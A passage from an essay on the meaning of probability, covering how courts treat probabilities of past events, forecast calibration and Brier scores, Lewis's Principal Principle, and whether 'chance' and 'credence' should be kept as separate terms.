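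The trial judge considered three explanations: a cigarette end Nulty had dropped, an electrical spark from a disused cable that was still live, and arson by an intruder. He thought none of them inherently likely, but found the cigarette the most probable. The spark would have required a chain of unlikely events, perhaps starting with a rat gnawing through unusually tough insulation. He concluded that if the other causes were very much less likely, the cigarette became "in law" the probable cause.

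The insurer appealed, relying on the case of the *Popi M*, a ship that sank in calm seas. The trial judge had ruled out the owners' other theories and the insurers' specific account of wear and tear, and had reluctantly accepted that a submarine hit the ship. The House of Lords reversed his decision in 1985. Lord Brandon said that Sherlock Holmes's rule, that whatever remains after eliminating the impossible must be true, works only when all the relevant facts are known. A judge may also find a case not proved.

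Toulson (2013), in *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council*, agreed that eliminating rival explanations doesn't automatically prove the one that is left. The council's lawyer had suggested giving each possible cause a percentage and checking whether one exceeded 50%. Toulson called this "intrinsically unsound". He accepted percentages for future events but said nobody could properly speak of "a 25 per cent chance that something has happened", because "Either it has or it has not." He said the court should ask whether the case for believing the explanation is stronger than the case for not believing it. He found that it was stronger and dismissed the appeal.

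The 25% came from an earlier case, *Hotson*, about a boy who fell from a tree and whose hospital was slow to diagnose his injury. The trial judge found a 25% chance that prompt treatment would have prevented his disability, and awarded a quarter of the damages. In 1987 the House of Lords refused to allow this. An older judgment quoted in *McGregor on Damages* (McGregor, 2009) gives the legal rule that a court decides past events one way or the other but evaluates the chance of future ones. This is a sensible convention about compensation, but it doesn't rule out a judge being 25% sure about a past event while still weighing the evidence.

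Toulson's remark resembles Neyman's refusal to assign a probability to a confidence interval once it has been calculated, but Toulson draws the line in a different place. He would allow a percentage for a future event, apparently even a unique one, while von Mises would refuse one for any single event, past or future.

*Court of Appeal bans Bayesian probability (and Sherlock Holmes)*, by the statistician David Spiegelhalter for Understanding Uncertainty, criticised the judgment. By the court's reasoning, he wrote, nobody could speak in court of the probability that the unborn royal baby was a girl, since its sex was already settled. He joked that he would have to tell his students the philosophy behind their course was now illegal. Briggs, another statistician, thought one judge had made a mistake but nobody had outlawed Bayesian reasoning.

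Bayes's theorem explains how an unlikely cause can be the probable one. Suppose that on a day like that one, the chance of a fire from a cigarette was 20 in 200,000, from the cable 1 in 200,000 and from anything else 4 in 200,000. Once we know there was a fire, these tiny chances become 20/25, 1/25 and 4/25, or 80%, 4% and 16%. For the *Popi M*, the weight on unknown causes would be much larger, and the submarine's probability might be well below 50%. So a Bayesian can agree with the courts about both outcomes. But she can't calculate the weight for "anything else", and Lord Brandon's worry about missing facts applies there.

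One reader of Spiegelhalter's post defended the court by imagining a judge who rules for an insurance company because insurers are usually right. The claimant would be in Mr X's position, losing because of the class he belongs to.

The Court of Appeal considered the test again later in 2013, in a dispute over cracked components (Mondaq, *Elementary My Dear Watson*, 2013). Some judges went on using percentages anyway. In *Probability reasoning in judicial fact-finding*, Hunt and Mostyn (2019) defend two family cases, one of which Mostyn had decided in 2014. In that case, a nurse believed that someone had turned off a seriously ill girl's oxygen. Either the nurse was mistaken, or a student nurse had done it by accident, or the girl's mother had done it deliberately.

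A lawyer asked Mostyn to decide first whether anyone had turned the supply off, and then who. By way of example, he put the first question at 55%. If he then treated this as certain and thought the student nurse more likely than the mother by 60 to 40, he would have to find that the student nurse did it. But the figures for the whole list are these:

| Explanation | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
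| Nobody turned it off | 1 − 0.55 | 0.45 |
| The student nurse, by accident | 0.55 × 0.6 | 0.33 |
| The mother, deliberately | 0.55 × 0.4 | 0.22 |

Deciding in stages would have established as fact something with a probability of one third. In the other case, from 2017, a judge considering a child's death put the probability of suicide at about 10%, and of accident and a deliberate act by a family member at about 45% each. He therefore found the allegation against the family not proved. When that case reached the Court of Appeal in 2018, Lady Justice King quoted Toulson with approval, and the court warned judges against this kind of reasoning.

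Hunt and Mostyn admit they are partly vindicating one of themselves, but the oxygen example is strong. The 55% was not a frequency, and the 2017 judge said his figures weren't accurate. The figures were useful because they kept the judges from discarding doubts they still had. A court that followed the restriction strictly could keep such figures under another name, but it would also have to rename the balance of probabilities.

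### Can anyone check a single-event probability?

If the Mars astronaut comes home, we can't tell from that one result whether a credence of 0.7 was right or 0.9 would have been better. But we can check a forecaster's track record over many questions. She is *calibrated* if 70% of the claims she gives a credence of 0.7 come true, and likewise for every other level of credence.

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also accounts for how informative the forecasts are. It is the average of (f − o)², the squared penalty that Lee applied to confidence intervals, where f is the forecast and o is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose three people forecast the same 20 unrelated events. Eight of the first ten happen, and two of the last ten.

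| Forecaster | First ten events | Last ten events | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.8 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.16 |
| Owen | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.25 |
| Ines | 1 | 0 | No | 0.20 |

Ruth's penalty is 0.04 for each of the 16 events that turned out as she thought likely and 0.64 for each of the other four, so her average is 0.16. Owen is perfectly calibrated but can't tell likely events from unlikely ones. Ines can, and she scores better than he does even though she is overconfident.

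The score also gives people a reason to report their actual credence. Someone with a credence of p who announces a probability of f expects a penalty of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when f = p.

Comparing forecasts with outcomes gives single-event probabilities a public test, which von Mises thought they lacked, but the test requires many forecasts. Eight of the ten claims to which Ruth gave a probability of 0.8 came true. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for that record runs from 0.44 to 0.97, so it hardly distinguishes her from someone whose claims come true half the time. We can check credences about digits of π that computers have already calculated, but some forecasts are never scored, such as those about what started the fire in Milton Keynes, because nobody has a confirmed answer.

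In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does, by choosing her forecasts partly at random. Events to which she gave a probability of 0.8 would then happen 80% of the time, even though her forecasts reflected no insight into particular days.

A frequentist can accept all these records, since forecasting is repeatable even when the event is not. But the reference class problem remains, because someone must choose which of the forecaster's predictions to count. Suppose all of Ruth's 0.8 forecasts about elections come true, but only 60% of those about spaceflight do. Then her overall record is the wrong guide to her forecast for Mars, and her record on spaceflight may be the wrong guide for crewed missions. Testing her separately on many such groups would help. *Resolving the Reference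 Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for one individual.

### Are people wrong about single events?

Psychologists have argued about whether questions about the probability of a single event have correct answers. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. About 85% of participants rated "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". This violates the axioms of probability, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

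The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected in the 1990s that the norm is disputed. To a strict frequentist, probability theory doesn't apply to Linda, so nobody can break its rules by ranking claims about her. He made the same objection about overconfidence. People who are "100% certain" of their answers to general knowledge questions are often right only about 80% of the time, but Gigerenzer denied that confidence in single answers has to match a frequency. He also pointed out that the errors shrink when the question is about frequencies. Far fewer people give feminist bank tellers the higher number when they are asked how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers.

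Kahneman and Tversky replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996). In 1983, they had themselves reported the effect of asking about frequencies, and had found errors in judgements of frequency too. In one study, people expected a few pages of a novel to contain more words ending in "-ing" than words with "n" as the second-to-last letter, though every word ending in "-ing" also has "n" in that position. They also argued that, whether or not one person's chance of survival has a definite numerical value, that person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and that most people regard this as true rather than meaningless.

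Gigerenzer reasonably objected that people in the experiment may not understand "probable" in the mathematical sense. But Kahneman and Tversky's example is still persuasive, and it applies directly to Mr X. Von Mises could refuse to assign Mr X the figure of 0.011, but he would still have to admit that Mr X can't die within a week without dying within a year. Anyone who bets more on Mr X dying within a week than within a year makes a logical mistake, whatever "probability" means.

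A frequentist can identify overconfidence without assigning a probability to any single answer. If someone says "I'm certain" a thousand times and is wrong 200 times, her error rate is a frequency, and it shows that her certainty is a poor guide to whether she is right.

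## One word or two

A frequentist may refuse to assign a probability to the Mars astronaut's safe return but still have a firm view on what her life insurance should cost. A Bayesian who puts the probability at 0.7 may admit that the number isn't based on any frequency. If they agree on this much, they may only be disagreeing about how to use the word "probability."

### Banning "probability"

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a way to find out whether two sides mean different things by the same word. He begins with William James's puzzle about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of it, to its right, behind it and to its left. Once people notice the two meanings, they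 have nothing left to argue about.

For harder cases, Chalmers bans the disputed word and its synonyms. He then looks for a claim, stated in the remaining words, that the two sides still disagree about and that would help settle the original argument if it were resolved. If there is no such claim, the dispute was verbal, unless the language has no other words for the subject.

Suppose we ban "probability", "probable" and "likely". *Chance* will mean the share of outcomes that a repeatable process would produce, according to its generative model, and *credence* keeps its meaning. Some of the quarrels over the coin then look like this:

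| Claim with "probability" | The same matter without the word | Still disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| "θ is above 0.5" has no probability | The found coin's bias doesn't vary from toss to toss, but someone can have a credence of 0.887 that it is above 0.5 | No |
| Nobody can speak of a 25% probability that something has happened | It has happened or it hasn't, and a judge can be 25% sure that it has | No |
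| After seven heads in ten, the coin probably favours heads | A reader should have a credence of 0.887, or 0.716, that it does | Yes |
| Nine heads and three tails are the same evidence whatever the stopping plan | Unchanged | Yes |

If the word "probability" were banned, frequentists who hold the strong view that it makes no sense to give g a probability would have to say that it makes no sense to be fairly sure g lies between 9.7 and 9.9 metres per second squared, and hardly anyone thinks that. But Matloff and Harrell could have conducted nearly all of their exchange about medical research without the word, because they disagree about whether researchers should publish conclusions that depend on a prior nobody can test.

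Chalmers notes that the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between some people and a substantive one between others. In 1937 Neyman regarded Jeffreys's theory of probability as legitimate, so they had little reason to quarrel over the word, though they still recommended different methods. Matloff accepts priors that data justify, so better evidence for a prior might well change what he calls a probability. Such evidence wouldn't have changed von Mises's mind about a single coin, because he had deliberately narrowed the word, as physicists did with "energy".

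Chalmers argues that once people agree on everything else about the two quantities, which one is *really* probability is only a question of usage, and it matters only to someone who cares about usage. Sometimes we should care. He mentions laws and contracts, and words such as "torture" that affect how people judge an act. "Probability" has a little of that power, because people associate it with casinos, insurance tables and physics. A company that announces "a probability of 0.9" that its drug works may sound better informed than one whose scientists say they are 90% sure. This is a practical argument for reserving the word for repeatable sampling processes, and it applies even when people agree on everything except usage.

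### Older proposals for two terms

In 1837 the French mathematician Siméon-Denis Poisson proposed a pair of terms much like the ones above. An event's *chance* depended on the event itself, regardless of what anyone knew. Its *probability* was our reason to believe that it will happen or has happened. In his example, a coin's construction almost certainly gives one side a greater chance than the other, but before anyone has tossed it, both sides have the same probability for us. This distinction completely answers Yudkowsky's puzzle about the covered coin, and it reserves "probability" for the Bayesian's quantity.

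In 1843, Antoine Augustin Cournot similarly distinguished objective probabilities, which measure how physically possible an event is, from subjective ones, which depend partly on our ignorance. He thought numbers based only on equal ignorance were useful for little except setting the terms of a bet.

A century later, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished "probability-1", or degree of confirmation, from "probability-2", or relative frequency. His *Probability as a Guide in Life* gives an example of each. A scientist who calls one hypothesis more probable than another, given some observations, means that the observations support it more strongly, which is probability-1. A physicist who says that a hydrogen molecule has a probability of 0.03 of having an energy in a certain range means that 3% of the molecules do, which is probability-2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's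 *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, the split is a prime example of what Carnap called explication, which replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. Carnap worked almost entirely on probability-1.

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *The Emergence of Probability* (1975) that the concept has covered both the stable frequencies of chance processes and reasonable degrees of belief since it emerged around 1660. Blaise Pascal worked on both. He calculated how to divide the stakes when gamblers break off a game, and he used similar reasoning in his wager on the existence of God, where repeated sampling is impossible. If Hacking is right, neither camp can claim that its meaning came first, though this history doesn't oblige anyone to keep using the word both ways.

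These writers didn't all divide the concept in the same place. Carnap's probability-1 is a logical relation between evidence and hypothesis, so it is the same for everybody, unlike credence, which can differ between two people. His probability-2 is a frequency, while Poisson's chance belongs to a particular coin even if nobody ever tosses it. Two words may therefore be too few. If we replaced "probability" with "credence" throughout, de Finetti and Jaynes could then disagree about whether "credence" means what a person believes or what the evidence justifies.

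### How credence should follow chance

David Lewis called himself a subjectivist but thought that science needs both concepts. Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, praises Carnap for recognising two kinds of probability but replaces both members of the pair. Instead of degree of confirmation he has credence, and instead of long-run frequency he has the chance of a single event, such as the toss at noon today. He then asks the reader some questions about that toss:

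- You are sure that the coin has a 50% chance of heads. What should your credence in heads be? It should be 50%.
- You also learn that the coin has landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, but you somehow remain sure that the chance is 50%. Your credence should still be 50%, because the earlier tosses are relevant only if they change your mind about the chance.
- It is now afternoon, and a fairly reliable witness tells you that the coin landed heads. Your credence should be close to 100%, even though the chance just before noon was 50%.
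- You aren't sure of the chance. Your credence is 27% that it is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Your credence in heads should be 0.27 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.8, or 62%.

Lewis's *Principal Principle* generalises these answers. Let C be a reasonable person's credences before any evidence, and let X be the claim that the chance of A, at some time, is x. Then

C(A | X and E) = x

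as long as the other evidence E is compatible with X and *admissible*, meaning that it bears on A only by bearing on A's chance. The witness's report is inadmissible, and so is a look into a reliable crystal ball, an example that Meacham uses in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*. Lewis had no exact definition of admissibility, but he thought that information about the past is generally admissible.

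Bayesians rely on the Principal Principle whenever they apply Bayes's theorem to the coin, because they multiply a credence (the prior) by a chance (the likelihood). A Bayesian therefore has to treat the 0.267 chance of seven heads when θ is 0.7 as her credence in seven heads given that θ, and the principle entitles her to do so. If chances and credences followed different rules, the product would have no clear meaning.

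Lewis also uses the principle to explain why chances obey the axioms. Suppose a toss had a chance of 0.6 of landing heads and 0.5 of landing tails. Anyone who knew this and had no inadmissible evidence would need credences of 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to more than 1. So if reasonable credences must obey the axioms, chances must obey them too. A frequentist doesn't need this derivation, because shares of tosses add up to 1 anyway. Someone who doubts the arguments from bets and preferences may also doubt the premise that reasonable credences must obey the axioms. But the derivation gives a believer in single-case chance a reason to use the same mathematics for chance and credence.

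The link between chance and degree of belief is also a reason to let them share a name. Shares of a field's area obey the probability axioms too, but knowing a plot's share doesn't tell you how strongly to believe anything unless something is about to land in the field at random, whereas knowing the chance of heads tells you how strongly to expect heads. Still, linked quantities may need separate labels, just as a price needs a currency even though an exchange rate links dollars and euros.

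The principle doesn't help us decide how confident to be that the found coin favours heads. Lewis held that the past is no longer a matter of chance, so if the coin's construction and the way of tossing it are already settled, the claim now has a chance of 0 or 1. Nobody knows which, so we can't set our credence by matching it to the chance.

A further difficulty arises if chances depend on what actually happens. Suppose we define a coin's chance of heads as the share of heads among all the tosses it ever gets, and it is tossed only ten times. If the chance is 0.5, exactly five tosses landed heads, so the credence in seven heads, given that chance, must be 0, but by the Principal Principle it should be 0.117. Lewis met a subtler form of this problem in his own theory, in which chances depend on the whole pattern of events, including future ones, and he later adopted a modified principle.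 *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug*, which offers a different solution, reports that philosophers had still not agreed on the right response.

### One meaning for everything

De Finetti accepted only credences as probabilities. In the preface that opens with his slogan that probability does not exist, he compared belief in objective probability to belief in the cosmic ether, or in fairies and witches. On his view, it is confused to ask for a coin's unknown probability of heads, though his representation theorem lets Bayesians keep a parameter θ for it in their calculations.

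This works well for coins. It is less natural for a radioactive atom, which physicists say has a definite chance of decaying within a year whatever anyone believes. Lewis replied, "Like it or not, we have this concept", and said philosophers shouldn't deny chance just because they find it puzzling. De Finetti could answer that the physicists are stating their beliefs about large numbers of atoms. Lewis would object that the frequency in any number of atoms could, by luck, differ from the chance. Banning the word "probability" doesn't end this disagreement, which is about whether anything in the world besides frequencies corresponds to the probability physicists assign.

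In a September 2026 paper, Vervoort argues for the opposite single meaning. In his version of the frequency view, an outcome's probability is its relative frequency under specified, repeatable conditions, to within some precision. That precision is typically about 1/√n for n trials, or 0.01 for 10,000 tosses, so Vervoort doesn't need von Mises's infinite sequences. The conditions include how each trial is started and how a person or device observes the result.

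Vervoort uses the conditions of observation to explain why probability seems to depend on what people know. Bob is waiting at a stop where one bus passes every hour, and puts the probability of a bus in the next five minutes at 5/60. Alice can see the whole city from a tower, and puts it close to 1. Vervoort says they are considering different experiments because they observe under different conditions, so each can be right about a different frequency.

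Vervoort also reinterprets an example from Jaynes. Eleven machines each fill a box with widgets. In ten of the boxes, one widget in six is defective, and in the eleventh, one in three is. Someone picks a box at random and draws a defective widget from it. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that the widget came from the bad machine's box is 1/6. Jaynes treats this as the probability of a hypothesis. Vervoort points out that a robot could repeat the whole procedure, and that a sixth of the defective widgets it drew would come from the bad machine's box.

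He is right about the widgets, which are another version of the coin from the bag. But he also conjectures that frequency models can absorb every *coherent* subjective interpretation, and he admits that he hasn't examined them all. He maintains that a subjective probability has coherent content only if it corresponds to an event in a repeatable experiment, or if people can test it indirectly. With that requirement, the conjecture can hardly fail, because any interpretation that doesn't translate into a frequency model counts as incoherent. The found coin is a case that doesn't translate, since the 0.887 is a frequency only for Bayes's table.

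The bus example has a similar gap. Suppose Bob sold Alice a ticket that pays $1 if a bus comes within five minutes. The same bus would settle the bet for both, yet Alice would gladly pay 50 cents and Bob would gladly accept it. To explain the trade, we need to say that they have different expectations about that bus, and "credence" is the word for such expectations. Vervoort doesn't forbid this, since his subject is probability in natural science, and he allows people a "subjective likelihood" that a dictator will start a war. His single meaning of "probability" is therefore close to the restriction, and he uses another term for what it excludes.

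### How people talk

Ordinary speakers have different phrases for the two quantities. Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, compared statements like "I am 90% sure" with statements like "I think there is a 90% chance". They expected people to use "sure" for what someone could in principle know, and "chance" for what seems random. They searched two years of *The New York Times* and found 361 suitable statements that used "sure", "confident" or "certain" and 604 that used "chance", "likely", "likelihood" or "probability". Coders who didn't know the hypothesis then classified each statement.

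| Kind of statement | Share using "chance", "likely", "likelihood" or "probability" |
|---|---|
| Based on calculation or logic | 94% |
| Based on trends or facts | 79% |
| Based on intuition or no stated source | 51% |
| About the future | 71% |
| About the present | 46% |
| About the past | 45% |

The differences are large and in the expected direction, but they are only tendencies. Speakers used one of the words for chance in nearly half of the statements about the past, so people regularly talk about settled facts in a way the restriction would forbid.

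In an experiment with 154 students, Ülkümen and colleagues asked whether "sure" or "chance" sounded more natural in statements about events such as a football result or the existence of intelligent life on other planets. The students chose each about half the time, but chose "sure" more often for events that they rated as knowable and for events that they thought would happen. The average number they gave was 75% with "sure" and 53% with "chance". "I am 20% sure" sounds odd, which makes it awkward to reserve "sure" for credences.

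Listeners notice the difference too. In another experiment, students read that one poker player was "70% sure" he would win a tournament and that another thought there was "a 70% chance". They tended to assume that the first was thinking about his own skill and the second about the skill of all the players. The 105 students in the main analysis gave the expected answer to an average of 7.8 out of ten such questions. Guessing would give an average of five.

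The choice of phrase also affects how people use evidence. Ülkümen and colleagues asked 299 students whether a friend, Tom, had worn a cap to a lecture the day before. The descriptions varied in the strength of the students' memory (a vague sense or an impression that he had) and in Tom's habits (he wore a cap a few times a week or almost every day). Half the students then completed "I am __% sure" and half "I'd say there is a __% chance". The two phrases produced similar numbers overall, but the strength of the memory had more effect on students who completed the "sure" sentence, and Tom's habits had more effect on those who completed the "chance" sentence. This is some evidence that people, at least American students, have two ideas in mind. It also suggests that the wording can lead people to give too little weight to relevant evidence, since a good answer should use both the memory and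 the habit with either phrase.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses two scales. On its likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Its confidence scale has no numbers and runs from "very low" to "very high", based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. In 2021 the IPCC judged, with high confidence, that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would likely warm the Earth by between 2.5 and 4 °C in the long run.

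The IPCC's "likely" often expresses a credence, because the amount of warming is a parameter with one unknown value and the IPCC lets its authors base likelihoods on expert judgement as well as on statistics. Its two scales therefore don't separate chance from credence. Its "confidence" is closer to resiliency. On these scales, heads could be "about as likely as not" for both a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias, with high confidence for the fair coin and low confidence for the other. The IPCC also uses "likelihood" differently from Fisher and "confidence" differently from Neyman.

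### What each policy costs

If "probability" means both a frequency and a degree of belief, people will mistake one for the other. Suppose a patient reads in a leaflet that an operation has "a 90% probability of success". This could mean that it worked for 90 of the last 100 patients, or that surgeons who have never tried it are 90% sure it will work. In the first case, the patient should ask how similar those 100 people were to him. In the second, he should ask how often such surgeons turn out to be right.

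The restriction prevents that confusion, but it can leave people without a number when they need one. In 2011 Barack Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. Fox and Ülkümen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, quote him as calling it "still a 55/45 situation". Bin Laden was either there or not, and nobody could sample the compound repeatedly. But if raiding the wrong house would have done as much harm as missing bin Laden, the raid was worth ordering at 55% and not at 45%, so the president needed at least a rough figure.

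The restriction removes only the word "probability", so an adviser could still say "I'm 55% sure". But people who give up the word may also give up the number, as Toulson did when he rejected percentages for past events. A frequentist who wants to avoid this should say that credences are useful and offer a name for them.

Separate names would do little harm if everyone understood them, but *Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* objects that Chalmers's method assumes we control what our words mean. The history of statistics supports the objection. Fisher chose the word "likelihood" to distinguish the concept from probability, but most people still treat the two words as synonyms. Neyman chose "confidence", yet most of the researchers in Hoekstra and colleagues' survey took it for a probability. "Credence" might be just as widely misunderstood outside philosophy.

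Another option is to keep "probability" and always say where the number comes from. A statistician can write that seven heads come up in 26.7% of sets of ten tosses if θ is 0.7, and that someone who starts with a uniform prior should be 88.7% sure that the coin favours heads after seeing seven heads in ten tosses. This takes more words, and a journalist may cut them. But a reader of the original will know whether to test the figure by tossing the coin or to question the prior.
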